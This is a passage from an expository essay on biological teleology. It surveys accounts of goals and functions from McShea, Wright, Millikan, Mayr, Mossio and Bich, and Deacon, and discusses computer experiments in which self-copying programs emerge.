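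Animals also stop pursuing a goal when they reach it or give up. Barandiaran and Rama allow for this by treating goals as transient attractors, which they link to how the animal maintains itself. This link matters more than the transience because it gives a reason to call the heart's normal beat better than fibrillation.

Some far-from-equilibrium processes undermine the conditions they depend on. For example, a convection current in a pan of water carries heat upwards, which reduces the temperature difference that drives it. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe how linked processes can limit each other's tendency to undermine themselves, so that each provides conditions the other needs. Such linked processes are a narrower class than attractors, and probably more promising candidates for having goals.

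### Guidance from a larger structure

Unlike Heylighen, who looks for goals in a system's own dynamics, Daniel McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that everything that seems goal-directed, from a food-seeking organism to a thermostat, moves within a larger structure that guides it. He later called such structures fields. His example in *Recent Research* is the sound that spreads out from a ship and guides a torpedo. Since the sound surrounds the torpedo almost wherever it strays, the torpedo can nearly always get back on course. Like the feedback account, this one doesn't require a future goal to act backwards in time, as a page about his work at Duke University points out.

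On this account, the direction comes from outside the system but need not come from a mind. *Field goals* compares a self-driving car that follows satellite signals to a waypoint with a sunflower whose head follows the sun. People put up the satellites, but nobody has to aim the sunlight at the sunflower. Even when people produce the signal, they may not want to guide anything, as when a ship's crew makes the noise that a torpedo follows.

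The account struggles to explain behaviour that nothing external is guiding at the time. *Field goals* holds that a sunflower's head would stop moving without the sun's rays, but young sunflowers swing back to face east during the night. The homeostat finds stable settings by blind trial, and nothing around it indicates which ones will work. The account may also be too broad. A bowl is a larger structure that guides a marble from every side, so the marble would count as goal-directed. McShea himself calls extending the account to human wants speculative.

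Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that mechanisms are not enough to make sense of goal-directed systems, though they do not deny that mechanisms are necessary. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which defends field theory, accepts that a dung beetle could not get away from the dung pile without its visual system and motor controls.

The mechanism lets the beetle respond to the field, and it also determines the direction of the response. If somebody swapped the connections between a torpedo's microphones and its rudder, the same sound would steer it away from the ship. We can work out where the ship is from the field, but the wiring determines whether the torpedo heads for it or avoids it. In many plants, shoots grow towards light and roots grow away from it. The light can be the same for both, so the difference must lie in the plant.

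## Natural selection in place of a designer

A plant whose shoots grew away from the light and whose roots grew towards it would soon die. An engineer connects a torpedo's microphones to its rudder the right way round, but plants have no known designer. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) offered an explanation that doesn't require one: plants that responded the wrong way left fewer descendants.

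### How selection can build an eye

Suppose most seedlings of some woodland plant grow straight up, but one in a thousand bends towards the light, and its offspring bend too. Suppose also that bending plants get more light and so leave 5% more offspring on average. The ratio of bending to straight plants then rises by 5% each generation. It starts at 1 to 999, and bending plants make up about 12% of the population after 100 generations, half after 142 and 95% after 200. The process needs only variation, inheritance and a difference in how many offspring the variants leave, so nobody has to prefer the bending plants for them to spread.

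An eye is a harder case because it has many parts that work together. Suppose an organ needs ten changes, each occurring in one birth in a million. The chance that a single newborn has all ten is 1 in 10⁶⁰. But if the first change is useful by itself, selection can spread it through the population, and the next change has to occur in only one of the many animals that already have it. In a population of a million, that happens about once a generation. A useful change can still disappear by chance if its first few carriers die young, so it may have to occur many times before it spreads.

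Natural selection can build a complex organ only if the intermediate steps are useful, or at least not very harmful. The steps towards an eye plausibly are. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can tell light from dark, a cup-shaped patch also detects where the light comes from, a narrower opening gives a rough image, and a lens sharpens it. Limpets have cup-shaped eyes, and the nautilus sees through a pinhole.

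Natural selection therefore removes the design argument's premise that no other hypothesis explains the fitting of parts to ends as well as a designer does. It also meets the condition Paley set for his watches, since the difficulty of explaining eyes does diminish further back if early eyes were much simpler than later ones. None of this rules out a designer, who might, for example, have made the laws of nature. Selection works only on things that already copy themselves, so it can't explain where the first of them came from.

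Selection can explain set points as well as organs. If ancestors whose bodies settled at other temperatures left fewer descendants, that explains our target of about 37°C without anyone having chosen it. Physiologists still have to work out why other temperatures were worse. Evolution was not aiming at 37°C, since future usefulness does not make a change spread. On the usual view, as Okasha puts it, Darwinism forces us to give up the idea that evolution is goal-directed, but not the idea that its products are.

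### Wright's formula

Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. The philosopher Justin Garson uses this example to ask how an effect of having stripes could explain why zebras have them. He answers that the deterrence that explains a living zebra's stripes happened in earlier generations. Tsetse flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, so striped zebras in the past left more offspring than plain ones, and today's zebras inherited the stripes.

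Larry Wright, who used the example of the plankton, proposed a general formula for such cases in 1973. The function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, and both are consequences of its being there. But we don't have hearts because they thump, so thumping is not their function. The formula also fits artefacts. A wheel is in a watch because it turns the hand, although here "because" refers to what a watchmaker knew and wanted. Wright's single definition thus covers both organisms and machines without mentioning a mind. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), much of the later literature refined Wright's idea, even where its writers denied doing so.

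Wright's formula needed refining because it covers too much. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose hose springs a leak and releases a poisonous gas, which knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is a consequence of the leak. Wright's formula therefore implies that the leak's function is to release gas, which is absurd.

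### Selected effects and broken hearts

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this result by specifying the kind of history that "because" refers to. Neander (1991, online 2022), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, takes a trait's proper function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The leak in the hose has no function on this account, because it does not descend from earlier leaks that spread because they released gas.

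Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a broader definition, which she describes as very rough. A thing has the function of doing F if it meets either of these conditions:

1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
2. Something whose own function is to get F done produced it, as its normal way of getting F done.

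A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did rather than on its present condition. A heart malformed from birth is a harder case, because it might not seem to be a proper copy of earlier hearts. Millikan's second condition helps explain why it still has the function of pumping, since the process that built it has the function of getting blood pumped by building hearts, even if that process went wrong this time.

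The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to. Millikan objects that a heart unable to pump would then not have the function of pumping, whereas clouds would have the function of making rain, at least as parts of the water cycle. She accepts that clouds function as rain-makers but denies that this is what they are for. Her account distinguishes the water cycle from a tree, since clouds are not copies of earlier clouds that multiplied because they made rain.

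Critics also pointed out that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. People talked about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and she thinks they could likewise talk about functions without knowing that selection is what makes something a function. Neander defends the theory without giving up conceptual analysis, which Millikan regards as a confused project.

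On Millikan's account, the functions of artefacts also come ultimately from selection. A knife is for cutting because somebody intended to cut with it, but the capacity to form and carry out intentions itself has a function that comes from selection. This reverses the design argument, which explained the purposes of organisms by the purposes of a mind.

A function can change as selection changes. Penguins descend from birds that flew, but selection has long favoured wings that are good for swimming. Many selected-effect theorists therefore count only recent selection. Garson also thinks that functions don't require copying. Neurons don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this can give them new functions within a lifetime. He would say the same of an infant's piercing cry if she keeps using it because it brings her father.

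But hard rocks outlast soft ones on a beach, and nobody thinks a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the items belong to a population, and admits that his earlier statements of the idea created new problems. His extension still seems worth pursuing, because learning looks more like selection than erosion.

### Teleonomy, and the difference between a goal and a function

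The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to describe the goal-directedness of organisms without suggesting that evolution follows a plan. Ernst Mayr adopted the word but defined it more narrowly. In the 1974 version that Nahas quotes, a teleonomic process "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". The program is mainly genetic. Natural selection shapes it over many generations, and it guides the organism's development.

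Mayr contrasted such processes with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end through physical law alone, as when a stone falls to the ground, hot iron cools or the marble settles in its bowl. A salmon's return to the stream where it hatched is teleonomic. The salmon's program exists before the journey starts, so the journey's end does not have to act backwards in time. Mayr thought that the program makes teleonomic processes goal-directed, and that negative feedback only makes them more precise.

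Nagel objected that the knee jerk seems to be as much a product of a program as the salmon's journey, but has no goal. He also objected that Mayr wanted to count clocks as goal-directed, though they run as automatically as anything Mayr called teleomatic. Finally, he argued that we can't see the program, so we must be identifying goals in some other way. Okasha rejects this last objection because how we recognise that behaviour is goal-directed is a different matter from what makes it goal-directed.

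Okasha's own reason for doubting Mayr's account is that the genome is not much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions around them, so it is hard to see them as a fixed set of instructions that start and guide everything. He thinks it more promising to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents its goal. On this view, a salmon could still be heading for its home stream even if the stream had dried up. He leaves open whether the idea would also cover a tadpole's development into a frog.

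Natural selection explains functions more directly than it explains goals. Zebra stripes have a function but no goal, and the same seems true of the knee jerk. Okasha notes that we can restate the goal of a swallow's flight as the swallow's own goal, to reach warmth, but we can't always restate a function as the organism's own goal. Nobody would say, for example, that the zebra is trying to deter flies with its stripes.

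Goals and functions can still be closely connected. If a bird's dance attracts a mate, and mating leads to chicks, both effects helped the dance to spread. Okasha thinks choosing one of them as "the" function is partly a matter of convention, so we can choose the one that is also the goal. The plankton are different, because the light they respond to is not a step on the way to the benefit. Selection explains why plankton and swallows contain mechanisms that steer them, but we have to study those mechanisms to find out what the organisms are steering towards.

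### Swampman and the first cell

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met them before, and that his words have no meaning.

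Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, and she applied the idea to organs. Swampman's heart is not a copy of any earlier heart, and nothing with a function produced it, so it does not have the function of pumping. Many people take this as a refutation of her theory. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. Everything we have found with such complicated, useful parts has the right kind of history, so these features are a reliable sign of function. But they don't give a thing its function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid but not what makes it an acid.

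Millikan (2014) argues in *On Swampkinds* that whether an organ works properly depends on the species of the organism it belongs to, and Swampman belongs to no species. Nothing about him works properly or improperly, except relative to what an observer wants from him. If cannibals could make good soup from his brain, for example, that would be as much its function as thinking.

This is hard to accept, because Swampman would die without his heart just as quickly as Davidson would without his. A surgeon could explain how the heart keeps Swampman alive without knowing about the lightning. Millikan is right that she couldn't explain why he has a heart by citing what hearts did in the past. The disagreement is partly about whether the word "function" should refer to what a heart does now or to what past hearts did that explains why it is there.

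Swampman's behaviour is a clearer case. If a fallen tree blocked the path to Davidson's house, he would walk round it, and he would get there from either side of the swamp, so he shows persistence and plasticity as soon as he exists. It would be strange to deny that his walk has a goal, since his muscles and nerves are doing what Davidson's do when we say Davidson has one. Yet the walk would not be teleonomic on Mayr's definition, because no evolved program guides it. So goal-directed behaviour, in the broad sense, doesn't seem to need a history of selection.

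Swampman is fiction, but life on Earth must have had a beginning. Suppose the first self-maintaining cell had a membrane that kept its contents together. If no earlier membrane had survived by doing this, this one had no selected effect. Its descendants' membranes acquired one, although they did only what the original had done. Millikan's point about complexity helps less here, because she was talking about something as complicated as a human being, and the first cell was much simpler.

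One reply is that selection could have acted on self-copying molecules, or on droplets that grew and divided, before anything counted as a cell, so the first cell's membrane may already have had a function. But the same problem then arises for the first thing that copied itself.

A selected-effect theorist would probably do better to accept that the first cell's membrane had no function. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends on history. A boy becomes a brother when his sister is born, without any change in him. Likewise, a membrane could do the same work before and after it acquired a function. *An organizational account of biological functions* instead bases functions on how the parts of a living system currently maintain it, so even the first cell's membrane could have one.

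### Whether selection bypasses the living organism

Critics of the selected-effect account complain that it gives functions no role in the living organism. If functions depend only on the past, saying that a heart is for pumping tells us nothing about what this heart is doing now. Cybernetics has been criticised for leaving out the agent, and Nahas extends this criticism to Mayr and Pittendrigh.

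A defender can reply that the past in question consists of what individual organisms did. Zebras survived because their own stripes kept flies off them, and selection is only a summary of many such events. A function also explains why the trait still exists today. The trait need not be common. Garson mentions the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1% of males look like females. Selection can keep this form at a low level, and its unusual features still have functions.

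Selection can also explain behaviour that kills the individual. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die afterwards. They make the journey because salmon that stayed at sea left no descendants.

A trait's selected effect need not be the organism's goal. A couple who use contraception want sex without children, and they are not mistaken about their own goal, even if sexual desire spread because it led to children. The complaint about idleness is therefore unfair if someone uses selection to explain why organisms have the parts and dispositions they do, but fair if someone offers it as a complete account of their goals.

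### Replicators in random code

Researchers can use computer experiments to study how copying could begin before there is any selection among copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes some earlier attempts. Thomas Ray started Tierra with a self-copying program he had written, and its mutated descendants came to include parasites. John Koza instead found self-copying programs by random search.

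In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Their programming language used only ten of the 256 possible byte values as instructions, such as moving a pointer, adding one or copying a byte. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into a string of 128 bytes, ran it for up to a fixed number of steps, and cut it in half again. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner. There was no score for rewarding programs, and the number of programs never changed.

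The team detected a takeover by measuring how far a text compressor could shrink the whole collection, since many copies of one string compress well. They did 1,000 runs of each of these kinds:

| Start | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with a low rate of mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
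| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that replicators were rarely present at the start. The runs without mutation show that programs can produce replicators just by rewriting one another. The hand-written replicator often failed to spread, partly because its partner could overwrite it when the partner's code came first.

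Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly through self-modification and interaction rather than through random starts and mutation. A follow-up from the same Google team has since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could recognise a single replicator before it spread. They then compared interacting programs with programs that a computer simply generated at random:

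| Method | Average number of programs tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, byte values as common as interacting programs make them | 1.7 million |
| Random, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set a pointer to the start of the partner's half. Generating whole new programs changes far more bytes than interaction does, so the team also tried mutating only one byte in 200 at each step. With the best mixture of values, a replicator still appeared after only 1.9 million programs, but with all values equally likely it took 950 million. Random change can therefore produce replicators faster than interaction does if the mixture is tuned. Replicators still need interaction to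 take over, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies.

Nobody wrote the replicators that emerged or asked for replication, but the experimenters made many other choices. They supplied an instruction that copies bytes, let programs write on their partners, and made every program the same length. Such choices affected whether replicators emerged. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the 2024 team saw none emerge even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes. A modified version allowed one of 25 bytes, but none emerged there either. Hand-written replicators often took over in both versions. In Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

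The experiments show that replicators don't need a designer if the rules are suitable. They don't show how often the rules of chemistry are suitable. People wrote the rules of the simulation, but that doesn't imply that somebody wrote the rules of chemistry.

A replicator seems to have the goal of copying itself, and the 2026 detector even tests for something like plasticity. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five rounds. It does this in nine separate trials and checks whether enough of the program reappears. A replicator passes because it produces the same outcome next to very different bytes.

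But a simple copying loop does not adjust to its partner. It writes over whatever is there, even if the partner is already a perfect copy. A damaged loop does not switch to another method of copying. It has nothing like the thermostat's sensor, so it can't respond to whether the copying has succeeded. Replication alone therefore does not seem enough for goal-directed behaviour, even in the broad sense.

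Replicators can acquire functions without having goals. In another version of the experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used one long strip of Forth code, and the computer started running it at random places. The replicators that spread there tended to have long padding in front of a short copying loop. The team thinks this is probably because starting in the middle of a replicator usually causes an error, and padding makes such errors less likely, though it also leaves room for fewer copies. If so, the padding is there because it protected earlier replicators, which gives it a function in Millikan's sense, even though it does none of the copying.

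## Self-maintenance as the source of goals

If the first cell had no ancestors, natural selection can't have given its membrane a function. Yet the membrane held the cell's contents together, and the cell presumably repaired the membrane. Some theorists think such mutual support is enough to give a living thing a purpose of its own, whatever its history.

### Autopoiesis and Varela's change of mind

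In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, including a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell's reactions make its membrane, for example, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

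This sounds like Kant's natural purposes, but Maturana and Varela denied that living things have purposes. According to García-Valdecasas's *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), they called living systems "purposeless" and held that purposes belong only to an observer's description. Mossio and Bich explain in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017) that Maturana and Varela were reacting against two theories of purpose. One made the genome responsible for the whole organism. The other appealed to the evolutionary past, which they thought irrelevant to how an individual works. Someone could reject both theories and still hold that organisms have purposes for some other reason.

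Varela eventually argued that life has an intrinsic purpose, in a paper with Andreas Weber that appeared in 2002, after his death. He had come to agree with Hans Jonas, who thought that an animal, unlike a torpedo, has a stake in its success. Weber and Varela traced this stake to metabolism. Unlike a stone, a bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself.

### Constraints that depend on one another

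Mossio and Bich think that the theory of autopoiesis takes the right approach but is too vague to distinguish organisms from other circular processes. Their own theory, the organisational account, starts from constraints, which are structures that channel a process while staying unchanged on that process's timescale. A sloping board constrains a ball rolling down it. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction because it speeds up the reaction and, unlike the raw materials, is left unchanged.

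The timescale matters because few structures in a body last forever. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on the organisational account, gives the example of skin. From hour to hour, skin limits how much heat and water we lose, but over about a month the body replaces the skin's material with new material it has made.

The ball does nothing to keep the board in existence, and an engine doesn't build its own cylinder. The biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that a release of energy does useful work only if something channels it, as a cylinder and piston channel hot gas. A cell, by contrast, uses some of the work it does to build the structures that channel its energy.

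Closure of constraints is an arrangement in which a system's constraints depend on one another for their production or upkeep. A much simplified bacterium has three kinds:

| Constraint | What it does | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Stops the cell's molecules from drifting away | Enzymes make its fatty molecules, using food that the transporters let in |
| Transporters, proteins that carry particular molecules across the membrane | Let food in | Enzymes help to make them, and the membrane holds them in place |
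| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that turn food into parts of the cell | Transporters supply the materials, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together |

Suppose a poison blocks only the transporters. Food stops coming in, so the enzymes have nothing to make fatty molecules from. The membrane then goes unrepaired until it leaks, and the enzymes drift away.

A cell can have closure without being sealed off. Food and energy constantly pass through it, and it doesn't make the sugar it lives on. The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen had already drawn this distinction. He held that an organism is open to the materials it transforms but closed with respect to whatever transforms them, because it produces its own enzymes.

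### From self-maintenance to a goal

Mossio and Bich's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions of its own existence.
2. It does this through closure of constraints, so the organism partly determines itself.
3. If a system determines itself in this way, the conditions of existence that it maintains are its goal.
4. So an organism has a goal, its own continued existence, whatever anyone wants from it.

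Not everything an organism needs to exist is part of its goal in this sense. A fox needs rabbits, but it doesn't make them, so they are not part of its goal. A bird's nest is a borderline case, because the bird builds it and the nest then helps keep the bird alive.

Premises 1 and 2 are biological claims that are hard to dispute for a cell. Premise 3 is the philosophical step. One point in its favour is that an effect can help to explain its own cause without backward causation, as with Kant's tree and its leaves. Larry Wright's formula for functions has the same pattern, but in self-maintenance the whole cycle occurs within one organism's lifetime.

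The premise also explains how an organism differs from a knife. Cutting bread does not help the knife continue to exist, so the knife's purpose has to come from somebody else. Mossio and Bich write that an organism's goal and its own existence "are one and the same thing".

But one can accept that a cell maintains itself and still deny that this is its goal. García-Valdecasas quotes the philosopher Peter Hacker, who points out that A may make B possible without being there for that purpose. Hearts are necessary for heart attacks, for example, but that is not their function. Mossio and Bich can answer that heart attacks don't help to keep hearts in existence. This answers the example, but they still need to explain why helping to keep oneself in existence is more than an unusual pattern of cause and effect.

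### How success and failure would follow

According to Mossio and Bich, a self-maintaining system has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, and this gives it norms, or standards of success and failure. A simple model shows where such a standard could come from. Let *L* be a cell's stock of enzymes and transporters, as a percentage of the normal amount. Suppose that wear destroys a tenth of the stock every hour, and that the cell makes new stock at an hourly rate of

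12.5 × *L*² / (*L*² + 2500)

*L* is squared because production needs both enzymes and transporters. Dividing by *L*² + 2500 stops production from rising without limit.

| Stock (% of normal) | Made per hour | Lost per hour | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | The stock stays the same |
| 50 | 6.25 | 5 | The cell recovers |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | The cell is on the edge |
| 20 | 1.7 | 2 | The cell declines and dies |

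A cell that loses half its stock recovers, while one that loses four-fifths of it dies. The dividing line, a stock of 25, depends on how fast the cell's parts wear out and how well they replace one another, and nobody chose it. On the organisational account, a cell succeeds by its own standard when it makes new stock faster than it loses it.

Failure is harder to explain for single organs, because Millikan's objection to Cummins about the heart that can't pump seems to apply here too. Barandiaran and Rama answer that the rest of the body still relies on the heart to pump. The liver and lungs can keep working only if blood reaches them, and this sets a standard that a stopped heart fails to meet. The standard can also change from minute to minute. Someone who hasn't breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual.

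But "the cell must replace its enzymes" seems to be short for "the cell must replace its enzymes if it is to survive". We can say the same of a flame, which must stay hot enough to vaporise wax if it is to keep burning.

The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a related gap in the theory of autopoiesis. In that theory, a network either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so a living thing can't do better or worse while it is alive. Nothing in the model cell registers how close its stock is to 25. Real bacteria do respond to trouble. When *E. coli* overheats, it makes extra proteins that repair or remove damaged ones.

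More recent versions of the organisational account therefore include regulation. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes regulatory constraints that respond to particular changes inside or outside the organism by switching the organism from one way of maintaining itself to another. This makes it more plausible that the standard belongs to the cell, since the cell acts on it. A thermostat also responds to how far the room is from its set point, so the remaining difference is that the cell builds and repairs its own regulators.

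### The water cycle, the candle flame and the hurricane

Any account that bases goals on self-maintenance has to explain why the water cycle doesn't have a goal, since each stage of the cycle also helps to bring about the others. Georg Toepfer, a philosopher of biology, instead counts such cycles as teleological.

Mossio and Bich reply that the water cycle has no closure of constraints. Its stages are just water changing from one form to another. The slope of the land channels the water, but the water cycle didn't make the slope. A river wears away its bed, but the water cycle would continue if it didn't. In the bacterium, by contrast, the membrane would soon fail if the enzymes stopped repairing it.

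A candle flame is a harder case. The philosopher Mark Bickhard points out that it vaporises its own wax and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. A hurricane also helps to sustain itself. Moisture releases heat as it condenses, and the heat strengthens the winds that draw in more moist air.

Theorists disagree about whether such systems constrain themselves. Some, including Bickhard, think that flames and hurricanes actively maintain the conditions they need. Others think that outside conditions are enough to explain their behaviour, and that "self-maintenance" only describes a pattern we see in them. Mossio and Bich have defended the view that these systems constrain themselves. They accept that this view, combined with the organisational account, implies that a flame has an intrinsic purpose. They add that this purpose would be minimal, because the flame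 produces only one constraint, its own overall structure, and so its parts have no functions.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, exclude the flame altogether, on the grounds that it doesn't produce and repair the constraints that sustain it. This is clearly true of the wick, but less clearly true of the air current, which is driven by the flame's heat and sustains that heat by bringing in oxygen. The flame begins to look like a very small case of closure if we count the heat and the current as separate constraints, but not if we count them as one structure. The account needs a rule for counting constraints that doesn't depend on whether we already think the thing is alive.

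### García-Valdecasas's objections

García-Valdecasas argues that non-living chemistry can meet the definition of autopoiesis. In an autocatalytic set, molecule A might speed up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set produces itself and lacks only a boundary. Maturana and Varela excluded such sets for that reason, but Varela also wrote that what makes something living is its process, not its materials. García-Valdecasas thinks this makes the boundary requirement look arbitrary.

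Mossio and Bich are more exposed to this objection because they don't require a boundary, and these three catalysts are constraints that depend on one another. They reply that they know of no clear non-living example outside theoretical models, and that any real chemical network complex enough to have closure would be at the edge of life. They may well be right, but what their account implies about such networks then depends on how complicated the networks turn out to be.

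García-Valdecasas also objects that the organisational account doesn't specify a beneficiary. He argues that a goal is good for someone or something, and we can't tell from a list of mutual dependencies who or what that is. In the autocatalytic set, each new A is a different molecule from the A that began the cycle, so the old A gains nothing. The set itself is only a group of molecules that a chemist has classed together.

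Closure alone doesn't identify the beneficiary, even if the constraints that depend on one another make up the organism. Mossio and Bich find closure both in a body and in each of its cells, and perhaps in whole ecosystems. When a tadpole turns into a frog, the cells of its tail kill themselves. This is a failure by the standard of each cell but a success by the standard of the tadpole, and closure doesn't determine which standard to use.

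His remaining objection is that self-organising flows, like the convection current in a pan of water, tend to undermine themselves. He appeals to a principle that such systems organise themselves to use up differences in energy as fast as possible. Physicists dispute how general this principle is, but if organisms consist of processes like these, we need to know what stops them from using up the energy differences that sustain them.

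### Deacon's coupled processes

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon's answer is that linked processes can hold each other in check. Sherman and Deacon (2007), in *Teleology for the Perplexed*, describe an imaginary chemical system of this kind, which they call an autocell:

1. A set of catalysts produce one another, and their numbers double with each cycle while raw materials last.
2. The reactions also produce molecules that stick together to form hollow shells, much as the outer shells of many viruses form.
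3. The shells form mostly where the reactions are fastest, so they tend to enclose some of the catalysts.
4. A closed shell cuts the catalysts off from raw materials, which stops the reactions, but it also keeps the catalysts from drifting apart.
5. If something breaks the shell where there are more raw materials, the reactions start again and form a new shell, or several.

The shells keep the catalysts from using up the raw materials nearby and then dispersing, while the catalysts replenish the molecules that the shells are made from. Together, catalysis and shell formation produce something that can repair and copy itself, which neither process can do alone.

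Sherman and Deacon use simple ingredients because they want to explain how purpose could begin where there was none. Researchers who try to build primitive cells often use molecules from living things, which evolution has already fitted to one another. Sherman and Deacon compare these researchers to a watchmaker with Alzheimer's disease who takes a watch apart, forgets doing so, finds that the pieces fit together, and concludes that watches might assemble themselves by accident.

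The autocell answers the objection about burning out, because the shell stops the reactions before the catalysts disperse. It is also a better candidate for a beneficiary, because a closed shell with its contents is a definite object. García-Valdecasas goes further, arguing that the linked processes form a higher-level constraint whose goal is to keep the whole intact. But an autocell sits inert until something breaks it, then re-forms if the right molecules are nearby. Anyone who doubts that catalysts without a shell have a purpose can reasonably ask why adding a shell would change that.

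### Dying for offspring, and wanting a ginger ale

If an organism's goal is its own continued existence, some animals seem to work against it. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs and die at about the time the eggs hatch. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal that threatens the hive.

A defender can argue that the bee's sting serves the colony's goal. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism may have closure, and a colony whose members feed, warm and defend one another is a plausible case.

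The octopus is more difficult, but one possible reply draws on how organisational theorists deal with metamorphosis. A tadpole destroys its own gills and tail, so it can't be trying to stay as it is. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* reports a proposal that what has to last is a continuous causal process linking one form of organisation to the next, even if no particular part or function survives. If this process can also run from a mother to her eggs, the octopus is helping it continue. But the goal then belongs to a line of descent rather than to the octopus. Mossio and Bich distinguish their account from theories of selected effects partly by saying that those theories are about lineages, so this reply would remove much of the difference between the two.

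People also have goals that have little to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama explain these by extending the idea of self-maintenance from bodies to habits. Repeating an action strengthens the brain connections that make it easier to repeat, so a habit helps to maintain itself. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that support one another makes up an identity, which can hold together or fall apart much as a body can.

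In one example, somebody at a party wants a ginger ale in a favourite old glass. They find none in the fridge or the pantry, and the shop has run out of the right brand, but a nearby café has some. They go to this trouble partly because they are thirsty, but also because the drink brings comfort and nostalgia and the habit is part of who they are.

Barandiaran and Rama identify goals by how behaviour unfolds, not simply by the state in which it ends. If the end state were always the goal, nobody could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Besides persistence and plasticity, they look for a suitable response to failure, such as trying again or moving on to something else that serves a larger goal. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same program shows no such response.

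Barandiaran and Rama apply these tests to a mistake babies make between about eight and twelve months of age. An experimenter hides a toy in one place at least three times, and the baby finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it in a second place while the baby watches. A few seconds later, the baby reaches for the first place. On their reading, the habit of reaching there has overridden the goal of getting the toy. Babies look at the people around them more after a wrong search, and they search correctly after a few more trials, which suggests that they wanted the toy all along.

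This explains how a goal can be a person's own without helping that person to survive. It works less well for people who want to change. Someone who gives up drinking or leaves a religion may be trying to break up the web of habits that formed their identity. Saying that a deeper part of the identity survives and wants the change could make every pursuit count as maintaining some identity, and then self-maintenance would no longer explain why a person has one goal rather than another.

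### Four terms and the demand for a test

López-Díaz and Gershenson complain that writers on biological agency run together four different things:

| Term | What the system does | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs in order to continue | A vortex, which forms a pattern but doesn't maintain its own constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it going | A machine whose goal comes from outside, or a process that merely settles to equilibrium |
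| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen | A thermostat, which corrects errors in a quantity that somebody else chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes the range of things it can sense and do | A system that only adjusts its settings within a fixed range |

Their "goal-directedness" is much narrower than the broad sense, which includes homing torpedoes. Because they tie it to keeping a system going, the problem of the octopus applies to it too. Anticipation, as they use the word, doesn't require conscious foresight, so a tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten, before the first frost, seems to be a candidate.

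They do not treat the four as stages that every system must go through in order. A virus, for example, can copy itself without being autonomous, because it relies on its host's machinery. They also do not require an agent to be alive.

The distinctions are partly a response to *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), which describes biological agency as "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco and Gawne reject the view that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. They call this view theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco adds that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of life risks implying that every organism has a hidden kind of self-awareness.

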